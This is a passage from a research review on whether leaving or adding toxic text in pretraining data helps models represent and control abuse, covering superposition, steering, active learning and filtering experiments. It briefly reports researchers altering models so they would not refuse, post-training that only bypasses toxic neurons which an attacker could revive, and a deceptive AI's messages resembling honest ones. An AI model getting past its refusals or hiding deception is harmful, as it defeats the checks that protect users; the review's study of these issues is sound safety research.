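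With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how often they were active. When all five were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions, and dropped the fifth. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

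Two forces produce these patterns, and without the ReLU step the error takes a form that shows both:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the direction for feature i and Iᵢ is its importance. The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features fully. The right-hand sum is interference, which grows as the features' directions overlap. Overlap causes little error when features are rare, because they are seldom active together and ReLU removes interference that pushes a value below zero. Elhage and colleagues found that a feature ends up in one of three states, with abrupt changes between them: absent, sharing space with other features, or in a dimension of its own.

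Elhage's team usually made all features equally rare, whereas a filter makes one kind of text rarer than the rest. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied the uneven case, with up to 10,000 equally important features. Leaving a feature out raises the network's loss nearly in proportion to how often the feature is active, so a filter that removes nine tenths of its occurrences also cuts the benefit of representing it by about nine tenths. In narrow networks, the most frequent features were more likely to be given a direction, and they took up more space. Wider networks represented rarer features too, adding them roughly in order of frequency.

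This gives the argument for exposure a plausible mechanism. A network that rarely encounters abuse can store it in a direction that overlaps with another feature's, with little harm in normal use because the two seldom occur together. Steering changes the activations at every token, whether or not any abuse is present, so the same overlap can then do constant damage. The opposite pairs in the toy network are an extreme example, since pushing one feature down pushes its partner up by the same amount.

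### Measuring the overlap

Li and colleagues measure this risk with a quantity they call entanglement. If vᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length one, its entanglement is

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

which is the largest absolute cosine similarity between that direction and any other. It is 0 for a feature at right angles to all the others and 1 for a feature that shares its line with another. If an operator shifts the activations by one unit along a direction with entanglement 0.8, some other feature shifts by 0.8. The measure takes the absolute value because opposite directions interfere just as much as identical ones.

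When there are more features than dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable. The Welch bound, which comes from signal processing, states that among N directions in M dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

√[(N − M) / ((N − 1)M)]

Among any three directions in a plane, at least one pair must overlap by 0.5 or more, and spacing the directions evenly at 60 degrees keeps every overlap at 0.5. For 12 features in 4 dimensions, the case that Li and colleagues studied, the lower bound on the largest overlap is √(8/44), or about 0.43. No set of 12 directions reaches that bound, and the best arrangement has a largest overlap of 0.5.

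A single feature's entanglement can be far below the bound if other features are more entangled. If one of the 12 features has a dimension to itself, its entanglement is 0, but the other 11 have to share three dimensions, and their largest overlap rises to at least 0.58. In a space with a fixed number of dimensions, making toxicity easier to steer would therefore make some other features harder to separate.

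The bound hardly matters in a full-size model. For a million features in 1,024 dimensions, it is only about 0.03, which leaves plenty of room to store toxicity separately. Whether the model learns to do so depends on the data and the learning process. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, though Guo and colleagues note that researchers have extracted millions.

### The Markov-chain experiment

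Li and colleagues tested whether more data reduces entanglement by training small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial sequences. The sequences came from three cyclic Markov chains, random processes that move around a loop of states with fixed probabilities. The chains shared the same four states but had different probabilities. The researchers counted each chain's four distinct sequences as features, making 12 in total. Each network had four layers but only four dimensions to carry information between them at each position in a sequence, so the features had to overlap.

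One chain represented toxic text. The researchers varied its amount of data, measured as a percentage of each other chain's, and trained the network ten times on each mixture from different random starting points. They then used probes to find each feature's direction.

When the rare chain contributed little data, its features were much more entangled than the others. As its share grew, their entanglement dropped sharply and approached the other features' average of about 0.8. This supports the claim that a network separates one kind of data poorly when it is trained on too little of it.

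The rare chain caught up with the others, but the experiment gives no reason to expect that making it more common than them would have separated it further. By analogy, a developer whose filter has removed nearly all abuse might gain by restoring some of it, but the case for upsampling abuse above its natural share needs other evidence.

The level of 0.8 is also surprisingly high, because twelve directions picked at random in four dimensions have an average entanglement of about 0.84. Even the well-represented features were hardly better separated than random directions. The experiment also did not include steering the toy network, so it does not show whether lower entanglement would have made steering less damaging.

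Frequent features do not always move apart in networks trained on real words, because many words occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) examines a network that compresses information about words into 800 dimensions. By the paper's test, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, in which related words overlap in ways that help to reconstruct them. Another 4,073 words relied on nonlinear filtering to remove interference. Slurs, threats and angry punctuation appear together so often that a network may benefit from storing them in overlapping directions, however much abuse is in its training data.

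Evidence that superposition works the same way in full-size models is still indirect. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a theory in which prediction error falls in proportion to 1/m as a network's width m increases. The exponent would then be 1, and a fit to published language models gave 0.91 ± 0.04. The review treats this match as a reason to test whether interference really causes the pattern.

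### What variation reveals a concept

The variety of examples in a corpus matters as well as their frequency. A network could not learn the difference between hostility and obscenity from a billion insults if every one of them was obscene. Researchers who work on identifiability study what variation unlimited data would need for someone to recover a concept from it.

*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) defines a simple concept as a direction *a* in a hidden space. An unknown function *f* maps a hidden point *Z* to an observation *X*, such as a picture or a text, and *X* has the concept to degree *b* if *a* · *Z* = *b*. The researcher has one general dataset and several others, each selected imperfectly for particular concepts at particular levels. In the forum example, one of these might contain mildly hostile posts, and another might contain posts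 that are both very hostile and obscene.

They proved that the concepts are identifiable, apart from their order, scale and zero point, under these assumptions:

- The function f is smooth and never maps two hidden points to the same observation.
- The directions of the concepts are linearly independent, so none is a combination of the others.
- The errors made in selecting the data follow a normal distribution.
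- The datasets vary enough in which concepts they select for and at what levels.
- For every pair of concepts, some dataset selects for one and not the other, and some other dataset does the reverse.

Typically, n + 2 datasets are enough for n concepts. For hostility alone, that means one collection of ordinary text and two selected for different levels of hostility. Earlier theories dealt with recovering the whole hidden space, which generally required at least as many datasets as the space has dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions and five concepts of interest, the requirement falls from about 1,000 datasets to seven. In tests on artificial data with two to four concepts, the recovered values accounted for 94% to 99% of the variation in the true ones.

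The condition on pairs corresponds to breaking correlations in regression. A developer whose only hostile text comes from one obscene forum would not meet it.

The theorem doesn't show what share of the training data should be abuse, however. It assumes unlimited data of every kind, so 0.1% abuse is as good as 10%. It also assumes that the researcher knows which dataset each example came from, but pretraining mixes documents without such labels. Rajendran and colleagues suggest that large models meet their conditions in practice because the training data are so diverse, but they don't test this.

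Their framework also explains why a common way of steering works. An operator collects pairs of true and false answers to the same questions, subtracts the false answer's activations from the true answer's in each pair, and averages the differences. If the pairs are varied, differences unrelated to truthfulness tend to cancel out, and the average points along the concept's direction. Steering a seven-billion-parameter model this way raised its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness from 25.7% to 28.8%, while steering in a random direction gave 25.8%. But steering towards truthfulness also raised the model's prediction error on ordinary text from 2.16 to 2.41. A refined version reached 29.5% accuracy, with an error of 2.61.

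Other results apply to next-token prediction itself. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) reviews a theorem that two models with exactly the same output probabilities must have the same internal representations, up to an invertible linear map, if their possible outputs are diverse enough. Language models easily meet that condition. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. But the guarantee fails if the outputs are only nearly the same, and the paper gives an example of two models whose outputs are very similar but whose representations are very different. This matters for rare behaviour because text that makes up 0.1% of a corpus has only 0.1% of the weight in the average error, so two models can score almost equally well and still represent that text quite differently.

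*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) proves that a model's representations are linear mixtures of separate concepts if the outputs are diverse and the context almost completely determines which concepts are present. Whether the second condition holds depends on the type of behaviour. An insult usually meets it because a reader can see that it is an insult, but a polite message from a deceptive machine may not, because it can be worded exactly like an honest one. More stories about deception would then help only if the context made the deception clear.

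### How little false text is enough

A study of truth and falsehood shows that a concept that depends on context can form its own direction even when it is rare. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sequences that paired two subjects with two attributes, such as France with Paris and then Churchill with British. Both attributes were correct in most sequences and random in the rest.

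A model that detects a false first attribute can predict the second one better, because it can assign the correct answer a lower probability. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, when there are very many possible attributes, the benefit per prediction equals the binary entropy of the share of false sequences.

| Share of false sequences | Benefit of tracking truth, in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 |
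| 1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 |

An even split is best, as in the statistical comparison of a rare group with a common one, but most of the gain comes before the split is even. Raising the share of false text from 0.1% to 10% multiplies the incentive by about 41, while raising it from 10% to 50% only doubles it.

Yet the networks formed a truth direction even when the incentive was tiny. With 1% false text, a one-layer model memorised the correct facts within its first 1,000 batches. A linear boundary between true and false sequences appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, when the model had seen roughly a million sequences, about 10,000 of them false. With 0.1% false text, the boundary appeared later. With no false text, it never formed in models whose weights were all free to change, but it did form in a simplified model with fixed attention, because that model could not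 learn to ignore the context.

In this setting, the direction forms later when bad text is a small share of the corpus, and only removing all of the bad text prevents it from forming. This is a reason to leave some bad text in the corpus, but little reason to add more unless training would otherwise end before the direction forms.

The incentive exists only because false statements cluster. Ravfogel and colleagues tested for this in real text, using news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the events with a definite label had not happened, and two such events occurred in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak evidence, because a truthful article can report that something did not happen. Abuse probably clusters much more, since one insult in a forum thread tends to lead to another. If the same mechanism applies,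 a model would learn more about hostility from whole abusive threads than from the same number of insults scattered through ordinary pages.

### Counting examples in real corpora

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for frequency thresholds in full-size models whose training data are public. They studied about two dozen factual relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city. For each relation, they used eight examples to fit a linear map from the model's representation of the subject to its representation of the answer. They then tested whether they could use the map to change the model's answer, for instance to make it predict that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. They call the share of successful changes causality, and use it to measure how linear the representation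 is.

They also counted how often the subject and the answer appeared together in the training data. For the OLMo models this meant searching about two trillion tokens for some 10,000 names and terms. The correlation between these counts and causality was 0.82, higher than for the frequency of the subject or the answer alone. Causality was consistently above 0.9 once the average pair in a relation had appeared together often enough:

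| Model | Joint appearances needed |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (7 billion parameters) | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B (1 billion) | about 4,000 |

Relations that passed the threshold early in training already had good linear representations then, so the number of appearances seemed to matter more than training time. The threshold is also very low, since a thousand appearances in two trillion tokens is one in every two billion. Common forms of abuse would easily pass it, even after fairly aggressive filtering.

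The model that failed to learn biographies after 3,000 repetitions had 70 million parameters, about a hundredth of OLMo-7B's, and had to store hundreds of thousands of unrelated biographies. These differences may explain why the two results look inconsistent. Both studies suggest that larger models need less exposure, although Merullo and colleagues caution that three models are too few to establish this. If it also holds for behaviours, the share of abuse in training data that works best for a one-billion-parameter model will be too high for a frontier model.

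Merullo's team studied existing models without changing their training data, so frequency may not be the cause. Relations about countries, for example, may be common and also unusually regular. The team also left out non-factual relations because they are harder to count. A tendency to insult people is even harder to count.

There were exceptions at low frequencies. Each star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average, yet OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars. Causality was just 44%. The model had learned the facts without storing them in a form that the linear map could change. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) draws the same distinction, using tests on 24 families of concepts. Steering by average differences works when a concept is linearly accessible. It fails when the concept is present in a nonlinear form, though a more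 elaborate method might succeed. If the concept is absent, no steering method can work. A developer who filters out most of a behaviour could end up with a model that still produces it in a form simple steering cannot correct.

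## Active learning: what happens when rare and extreme examples are sought out

Engineers who build abuse detectors often have too few examples of abuse. They can collect millions of comments cheaply, but they have to pay people to label them, and hardly any are abusive. Many engineers use active learning, in which a classifier trained on the labels so far helps choose which comments people label next. This practical method is related to optimal design, and it gives some evidence about what a model gains when someone deliberately looks for rare and difficult examples.

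### Choosing what to label

In active learning, people label a small starting set of comments, and engineers train a classifier on it. The engineers then run the classifier on all the unlabelled comments and score each one by how informative its label would probably be. People label the highest-scoring batch, the engineers retrain the classifier, and the process repeats until the budget runs out.

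The simplest score measures uncertainty. If P(y | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to label y for comment x, uncertainty sampling picks the comment with the largest value of

U(x) = 1 − maxᵧ P(y | x)

A comment with a 50% chance of being abusive scores 0.5, and one with a 99% chance scores 0.01. Some engineers use the gap between the two most likely labels or the entropy of all the probabilities, but with only two labels, all three measures rank the comments in the same order. The rule matches design theory for logistic regression, where borderline comments have the largest P(1 − P).

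*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) points out two differences between active learning and classical experimental design. The doctor in the drug trial can create any dose and repeat it, whereas an active learner has to choose from existing comments and would gain nothing by labelling the same one twice. Design theory also usually assumes that the model has the right form. The paper does not make this assumption, so its approach suits language better.

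### Searching for a one-per-cent class

Suppose a pool of 100,000 comments contains 1,000 harmful ones, and the budget covers 1,000 labels. A random sample of 1,000 comments will contain 10 harmful ones on average, and usually between 4 and 16.

Now suppose the engineers have a rough classifier. It gives probabilities near one half to 400 of the harmful comments and 1,980 (2%) of the harmless ones. If people label 1,000 of these 2,380 borderline comments, they find about 168 harmful ones.

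| Selection | Harmful share of the comments it draws from | Harmful comments in 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1% | 10 |
| Uncertain, with a rough classifier | 17% | 168 |
| Uncertain, with accurate probabilities | 50% | 500 |

The last row shows an upper limit. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, half of the comments it rates at 50% are harmful, so uncertainty sampling drifts towards an even split between harmful and harmless comments even if nobody aims for one. To yield 500 harmful comments, though, the pool would need 1,000 comments rated at 50%. Engineers could find more harmful comments by labelling those with the highest probabilities, but these would mostly be flagrant insults that the classifier already recognises.

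The search also needs a few harmful comments to start from, because a classifier can't learn to tell harmful comments from harmless ones without examples of both. A random sample of twenty comments from this pool has an 82% chance of containing no harmful ones.

### Abuse detectors that learned from fewer examples

Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022), in *Is More Data Better?*, tested uncertainty sampling on two sets of comments that people had already labelled, one from Wikipedia editors and one from Twitter. They hid the labels and revealed each one only when the algorithm selected that comment. From each source they built pools of 20,000 comments, of which 50%, 10% or 5% were abusive. They started with 20 comments, added 50 at a time up to 2,000, and retrained a small pretrained language model as a classifier after each batch. They measured success by the F1 score, which balances missed abuse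 against false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

On three of the six pools, the classifier needed 170 labels to reach 90% of the score it achieved with all 20,000. Uncertainty sampling had a larger advantage over random selection when abuse was rarer. On the Wikipedia pools with 5% and 10% abuse, it reached the 90% mark with 100 to 150 fewer labels. As in the worked example, the labelled set moved towards an even split between abusive and non-abusive examples.

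On the Wikipedia pool with 5% abuse, the classifier scored 0.855 with selected comments and 0.807 with the whole pool. The first score is slightly inflated because it is the best from any stage of the process. The whole pool included every abusive comment that the algorithm could have selected, so the improvement came from leaving out ordinary comments. Adding abuse to a pretraining corpus is different because the ordinary text stays in. On the evenly split Wikipedia pool, selection gave no improvement over using all 20,000 comments.

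The choice of starting examples also mattered. When Kirk and colleagues chose the first 20 comments at random, a third of the runs failed on the Wikipedia pool with 10% abuse, and all of them failed at 5%. This was partly bad luck, since each experiment was repeated only three times and 20 random comments from the 5% pool have only a 36% chance of containing no abuse. To fix the problem, the team picked the first comments with a list of offensive keywords, which can be useful for finding initial examples even though such lists make poor filters.

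Pretraining also greatly reduced the number of labels needed. On the evenly split Wikipedia pool, a simpler classifier with no pretraining needed 1,570 labels to match the performance that the pretrained one reached with 170. The pretrained model must already have encoded much of what separates abuse from ordinary speech. This fits the argument for exposing models to bad behaviour, but Kirk and colleagues did not vary the pretraining text, so their results don't show whether a model pretrained on filtered text would have needed more labels.

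Companies use similar methods. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an OpenAI moderation system that relied on active learning to capture rare events. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) reports that with a new active learning method, Google needed orders of magnitude less data to fine-tune language models to recognise unsafe advertisements.

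### Writing the hard examples

An algorithm can select only from comments that someone has already written. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, had 20 trained annotators write new ones. The team first trained a classifier on about 469,000 entries from 11 older datasets. The annotators then tried to write hateful text that the classifier would label harmless, or harmless text that it would label hateful. The team retrained the classifier on the results after each round. Four rounds produced 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful.

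In the later rounds, half the entries were small edits that reversed the label of an existing entry. An annotator might redirect an attack from an ethnic group to the local council, or turn an insult into praise. Each pair changes the meaning while keeping the offensive-sounding words nearly the same, which is what design theory recommends for features that usually occur together.

The annotators fooled the first classifier with 54.7% of their entries and the last with 27.7%, although they had become more skilled by then. On HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 test cases, accuracy rose from 60% to 95%. HateCheck is not a fully independent test, because the annotators had received advice about weaknesses that it also covers.

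A classifier trained only on the second round's roughly 8,000 well-chosen entries scored 74.9 out of 100 on the final round's test, while one trained on the 469,000 older, ordinary entries scored 60.9. The test favours the second-round data because both came from the same project, although people whose writing was absent from the training data wrote about half of the test.

The blatant material was the easiest to detect. The classifiers missed only 18% of threats, compared with 46% of subtle animosity and 55% of praise for hateful people or organisations. The balance between hateful and harmless entries may also have mattered. The first round was 65% hateful and had no edited pairs. The classifier trained on it recognised 91% of HateCheck's hateful cases but only 67% of the harmless ones, fewer than its predecessor did. The final classifier recognised 95% of the hateful cases and 93% of the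 harmless ones. Vidgen and colleagues did not test the edited pairs separately, so the improvement could also have come from the additional data.

Variety was hard to maintain even with human writers. In the second round, some annotators reused a template that attached the same negative statement to one group after another. The classifier quickly learned the pattern, and the team banned templates.

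### Examples that no model learns from

A model can also be uncertain about an example because it is unable to learn it. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight active learning methods on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. Across five models and four datasets, the methods did little or no better than random selection, and sometimes worse.

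To find out why, the team tracked the probability a model gave to the correct answer during training. For 25–30% of the examples, that probability stayed low throughout. Many of these questions required the model to read words in the picture, which it could not do, or depended on facts that the picture didn't show. Others had several correct answers. Karamcheti and colleagues call such groups collective outliers, because the examples cluster together and may not look odd individually. The selection methods chose large numbers of them early on, and the models stayed just as uncertain afterwards.

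When the team removed the hardest half of the pool, active learning became two to three times as efficient as random selection. This explains the failure but isn't a practical fix, because the team needed labels for the whole pool to identify the hardest half.

Abusive language probably has its own collective outliers. Whether "nice work, as usual" is an insult depends on the rest of the conversation, and people disagree about many veiled remarks. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among Vidgen's annotators fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.52 in the fourth, when the material was subtler. A developer who selected pretraining documents by how badly a model predicts them would similarly risk wasting selections on random characters and corrupted pages, which are also hard to predict. But whether an example is learnable depends on the model, so a question about the words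 on a sign stops being an outlier once a model can read text in images.

### Easy examples first

Seeking out difficult examples can also be a mistake when there are few examples in total. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, explain this with a model of data that has an easy region and a hard one. In their illustration, 80% of cases are easy, errors fall exponentially with the number of examples, and a hard example does a tenth as much as an easy one to reduce the exponent. With m₁ easy and m₂ hard examples, the total error is

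0.8 e^(−m₁) + 0.2 e^(−0.1m₂)

At the start, one more easy example reduces the error 40 times as much as one more hard one, but the benefit of easy examples runs out much sooner. If the learner has been sampling at random, the two become equally valuable at a total of about 4.7 on this artificial scale, and after that hard examples are worth more.

The same reversal appeared in experiments with images. When only one to ten pictures per category could be labelled in each round, the usual methods, including uncertainty sampling, did as well as random selection or worse. Picking a varied set of typical pictures worked much better. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories, training on ten typical labelled pictures and many unlabelled ones gave 93.2% accuracy, 39.4 percentage points more than with ten random labelled pictures. Uncertainty sampling worked better than picking typical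 pictures when the labelling budget was larger.

Poor uncertainty estimates did not explain the failure at small budgets. When Hacohen and colleagues repeated the test with uncertainty scores from a network trained on the full labelled dataset, the uncertain examples were still a bad choice.

The switching point depends on the task, and the team left predicting it to later work. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) presents a procedure for choosing between small-budget and large-budget strategies for a given dataset. The procedure made the same choices when different methods were used as the small-budget and large-budget strategies.

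Even in an enormous pretraining corpus, the budget for a particular kind of abuse may be small. If the pattern holds for language models, a developer who restores a limited amount of filtered text should start with common, recognisable forms of abuse and add veiled or unusual ones only when the common forms are well covered. Similarly, Gu and colleagues found that a model learned invented biographies better when it saw fewer of them more often.

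### The bias in a selected sample

Selection makes harmful comments look more common than they are. In the worked example, 17% of the selected comments are harmful, compared with 1% of the pool, so a classifier trained on them will tend to flag too many harmless comments.

The standard correction is importance weighting. In the algorithm that Beygelzimer and colleagues propose, the learner looks at each comment, sets a probability p of asking for its label, and lets a random draw decide. If it gets the label, it gives the comment a weight of 1/p. A classifier's average loss over T comments is then estimated as

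(1/T) Σ (Qₜ/pₜ) × lossₜ

where Qₜ is 1 if comment t received a label and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average, because a comment with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts ten times when it appears. As *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains, the correction can be exact because the algorithm set the probabilities itself.

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a single sample. Suppose the engineers label each of the 2,380 borderline comments with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.0005, which again takes about 1,000 labels. The weights are then 2.5 and 2,000. On average, the weighted count of harmful comments is the true 1,000. But 600 of those comments are outside the borderline group, and about 74% of the time the sample includes none of them. The estimate is then only about 400. If the sample includes one,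 the estimate is about 2,400. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that their method eventually finds the best available classifier if no probability falls below some fixed minimum, but the guarantee weakens as that minimum shrinks.

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) addresses the same difficulty in evaluation. After a developer updates a language model, people check some of its answers, and a second model acts as a judge and helps choose which ones. The usual design rarely selects answers the judge is confident about, so the method has to allow for a confident mistake that would carry an enormous weight. In the paper's tests, this design needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Zhou and colleagues instead give each answer a minimum probability of being selected, in proportion to how far the judge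 could have overestimated the result.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) found in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* that the correction improved linear regression but made small image-recognition networks perform about the same or slightly worse. A flexible network fits its training examples too closely, so its training loss underestimates its error on new cases. Training on unusually hard examples raises that loss, so the two biases partly cancel. Farquhar and colleagues expect the correction to be more useful when a model overfits less, which may be the case for a language model that sees most documents only once.

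Importance weighting would largely defeat the purpose of upsampling abuse in a pretraining corpus. If a developer raises the share of abuse from 1% to 10%, weighting abusive documents by 0.1 and the rest by 1.1 restores the average training objective to what it was at 1%. The model would no longer learn that a tenth of all text is abusive, but training would also lose the extra pressure to represent abuse separately. Any remaining benefit would come from seeing a wider variety of abuse, or from less noisy training.

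Farquhar and colleagues require every example to have some chance of being chosen, because weights cannot correct for examples that are never selected. Weights also cannot make up for a whole category that a filter has deleted, which is an argument for keeping a small random sample of what the filter would otherwise remove.

### Synthetic insults

A developer who is short of abusive text could have a language model write more. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, tested whether such text is an adequate substitute when training a detoxifier, a model that rewrites offensive sentences politely without changing their meaning. This training requires pairs of toxic and neutral sentences. The team altered several language models internally so that they would not refuse, had them turn neutral sentences into toxic ones, and trained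 a detoxifier on each model's output.

On a test set written by people, the detoxifier trained on human text scored 0.481 on a combined measure of politeness, preserved meaning and fluency. Detoxifiers trained on synthetic versions of the same dataset's neutral sentences scored 0.428 to 0.459. Those trained on synthetic versions of negative film reviews scored 0.322 to 0.362, largely because they preserved less of the original meaning.

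Pletenev and colleagues blame the synthetic text's lack of variety. The human data contained 390 distinct insults, and the synthetic sets contained 293 to 386. The synthetic sets also used them less evenly. One model used a single swear word 15,413 times, while the most common one in the human data appeared 6,080 times.

The explanation is plausible, but the number of distinct insults doesn't predict the scores well. One set based on film reviews had 386 distinct insults, almost as many as the human data, but its detoxifier scored only 0.338. Among the sets based on the original neutral sentences, the one with the fewest produced a better detoxifier than the one with 342. Repetition, altered meaning and unnatural phrasing may all have affected the scores. A large volume of synthetic abuse is still a doubtful replacement for a smaller amount of real abuse, especially if a developer wants to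 cover many forms of it.

### From detecting abuse to writing it

Developers can use active learning directly for the classifiers that sort a corpus and for post-training data. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd et al., 2026) uses the information matrix to choose which outputs to show people when learning their preferences. With an image-generation model, this method needed fewer comparisons than random selection. People pick the better output in each comparison, so a bad output can serve as an example of what to avoid.

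Pretraining gives the model no such label, so it learns to imitate every insult in the corpus. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledged that someone could use their dataset to train a generator of hate speech, though they thought it was too small to produce a powerful one. Pretraining on the same entries would, by design, train a model to generate hate speech.

The side effects of oversampling are also easier to undo in a classifier than in a language model. If engineers raise the share of abuse in a classifier's training data from 1% to 50%, a well-specified logistic classifier overestimates the log-odds of abuse by about 4.6 for every comment. Engineers can correct this by subtracting 4.6 from each estimate. They can't correct a language model by subtracting a single number, because its tendency to write abuse is spread through its weights and varies with the context.

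The harmless half of Vidgen's dataset may be more useful for training a language model than the hateful half. Friendly swearing, quoted slurs and neutral discussions of minorities help show where abuse begins, and a developer can add them to a corpus without giving the model more abuse to imitate. The model still needs some abusive examples to learn the difference, but partly filtered web text already contains some.

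## Pretraining experiments with toxic text

Two teams have directly tested the argument for exposing models to toxic text, using controlled pretraining runs. One removed toxic documents from ordinary web data. The other added posts from an abusive forum and then tried to suppress the model's abusive output after pretraining.

### What models lost when filters removed toxic text

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing one aspect of the corpus at a time. For the toxicity experiments, they scored each document with Perspective API, Google's automatic toxicity classifier, and removed every document above a threshold. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

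They measured detection by fine-tuning each model on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text. They measured toxic output by prompting the models without fine-tuning them and counting the toxic continuations. The table shows the results for C4 without its word-list rule, as percentage changes from the model trained on the whole dataset.

| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Detection | Toxic output | Question answering |
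|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.4 | +15.6 | +1.7 |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9 | −9.0 | −0.7 |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6 | −23.8 | −1.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8 | −35.0 | −2.0 |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2 | −52.1 | −2.7 |

Filtering reduced toxic output much more than it reduced the models' ability to detect toxicity. A threshold of 0.5 cut toxic output by about a third and detection by less than 2%. The strictest filter hurt detection more, mostly on the hardest material. On the last round of entries that Vidgen's annotators wrote to fool classifiers, the chance that a model ranked a hateful entry above a harmless one fell from 84% to 76%. On ToxiGen it fell only from 91% to 90%. Fine-tuning the models on labelled examples for 10,000 steps before these tests did not make up for what the filter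 had removed.

Longpre and colleagues recommend the inverse filter when the main goal is recognising toxic text, but its benefit is small and they trained each model only once. They list two sets of detection scores for unfiltered C4, which differ by 1.9 points on one of the four test sets, almost as much as the inverse filter gained there. The two sets' averages over all four tests agree closely, so the averages in the table are more reliable than the individual results.

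The drop in question-answering performance is harder to interpret. Longpre and colleagues suggest that it may just reflect a smaller corpus, but they trained every model for the same number of steps, and a quality filter that removed more than half of C4 still raised the average question-answering score by 0.7%. Some toxic documents are probably useful for reasons other than their toxicity. High-toxicity documents tended to have higher quality scores than low-toxicity ones, and in the Pile, another large corpus, books scored high on both measures because well-edited prose can contain strong language and sex.

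Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should prioritise a model's ability to recognise toxic text when choosing pretraining data, and use later methods to curb toxic output. They did not test whether those methods work as well on a model trained on more toxic text. Li and colleagues suspected that they work better on such a model.

### Post-training as a bypass

The suspicion came from research on what post-training does inside a model. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studied GPT-2 medium, an early model with 24 layers. Each layer has 4,096 neurons that, when active, each add a fixed vector to the model's running representation of the text. Lee's team trained a linear probe to detect toxicity, using about 560,000 labelled comments, then looked for neurons whose vectors pointed the same way as the probe. Some of these vectors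 made swear words more likely, and others insults such as "idiots". Subtracting one such vector in the last layer lowered the average toxicity of the model's continuations from 0.453 to 0.305.

Lee and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the model on pairs of polite and toxic continuations of the same sentence, making the polite one more likely and the toxic one less likely. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the weights hardly changed, and the toxic vectors were still there. Small changes spread over many layers had shifted the model's activations away from the regions that trigger the toxic neurons. They could easily reactivate those neurons and restore the toxic behaviour.

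If post-training cannot easily erase toxicity, Li and colleagues asked, "why not strengthen it in the first place", so that the model better recognises when its own output is toxic? But the same finding supports keeping toxic text out of pretraining, because an attacker can revive a mechanism that survives post-training. Li and colleagues did not test whether someone could fine-tune the toxicity back into their models.

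In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later found evidence of a more complicated mechanism in GPT-2 medium and three newer models. Setting only the toxic neurons in each pre-DPO model to their post-DPO activations reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. The rest came from small shifts in neurons throughout the network. Slightly more than half of these neurons moved away from the toxic direction, and the others moved towards it. The weights again changed very little, so "bypass" still fits. But if the effect depends on so many small shifts, it is less obvious that strengthening the toxic neurons would make DPO more effective.

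### The OLMo-1B runs

Li and colleagues pretrained OLMo-1B on six mixtures of text. Every mixture contained the same 20.1 billion tokens of C4, so that a shortage of clean text could not make any model worse. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum, in steps of 5% from 0% to 25%. They regarded 25% as far too much and included it to ensure the best share lay within the range. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds.

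C4 itself contains toxic text. Without the word-list rule, about a quarter of it scored above 0.5 for toxicity in Longpre's study. Even when Longpre's team applied the rule, a model trained on the remaining pages produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 32% of harmless prompts. The "clean" OLMo models were therefore almost certainly trained on some abuse. The smallest addition, 5%, is already more than the toxic share that Gehman and colleagues found in GPT-2's training data. The runs therefore don't test the range between the "clean" data and the 5% addition, where a developer would end up by filtering less strictly.

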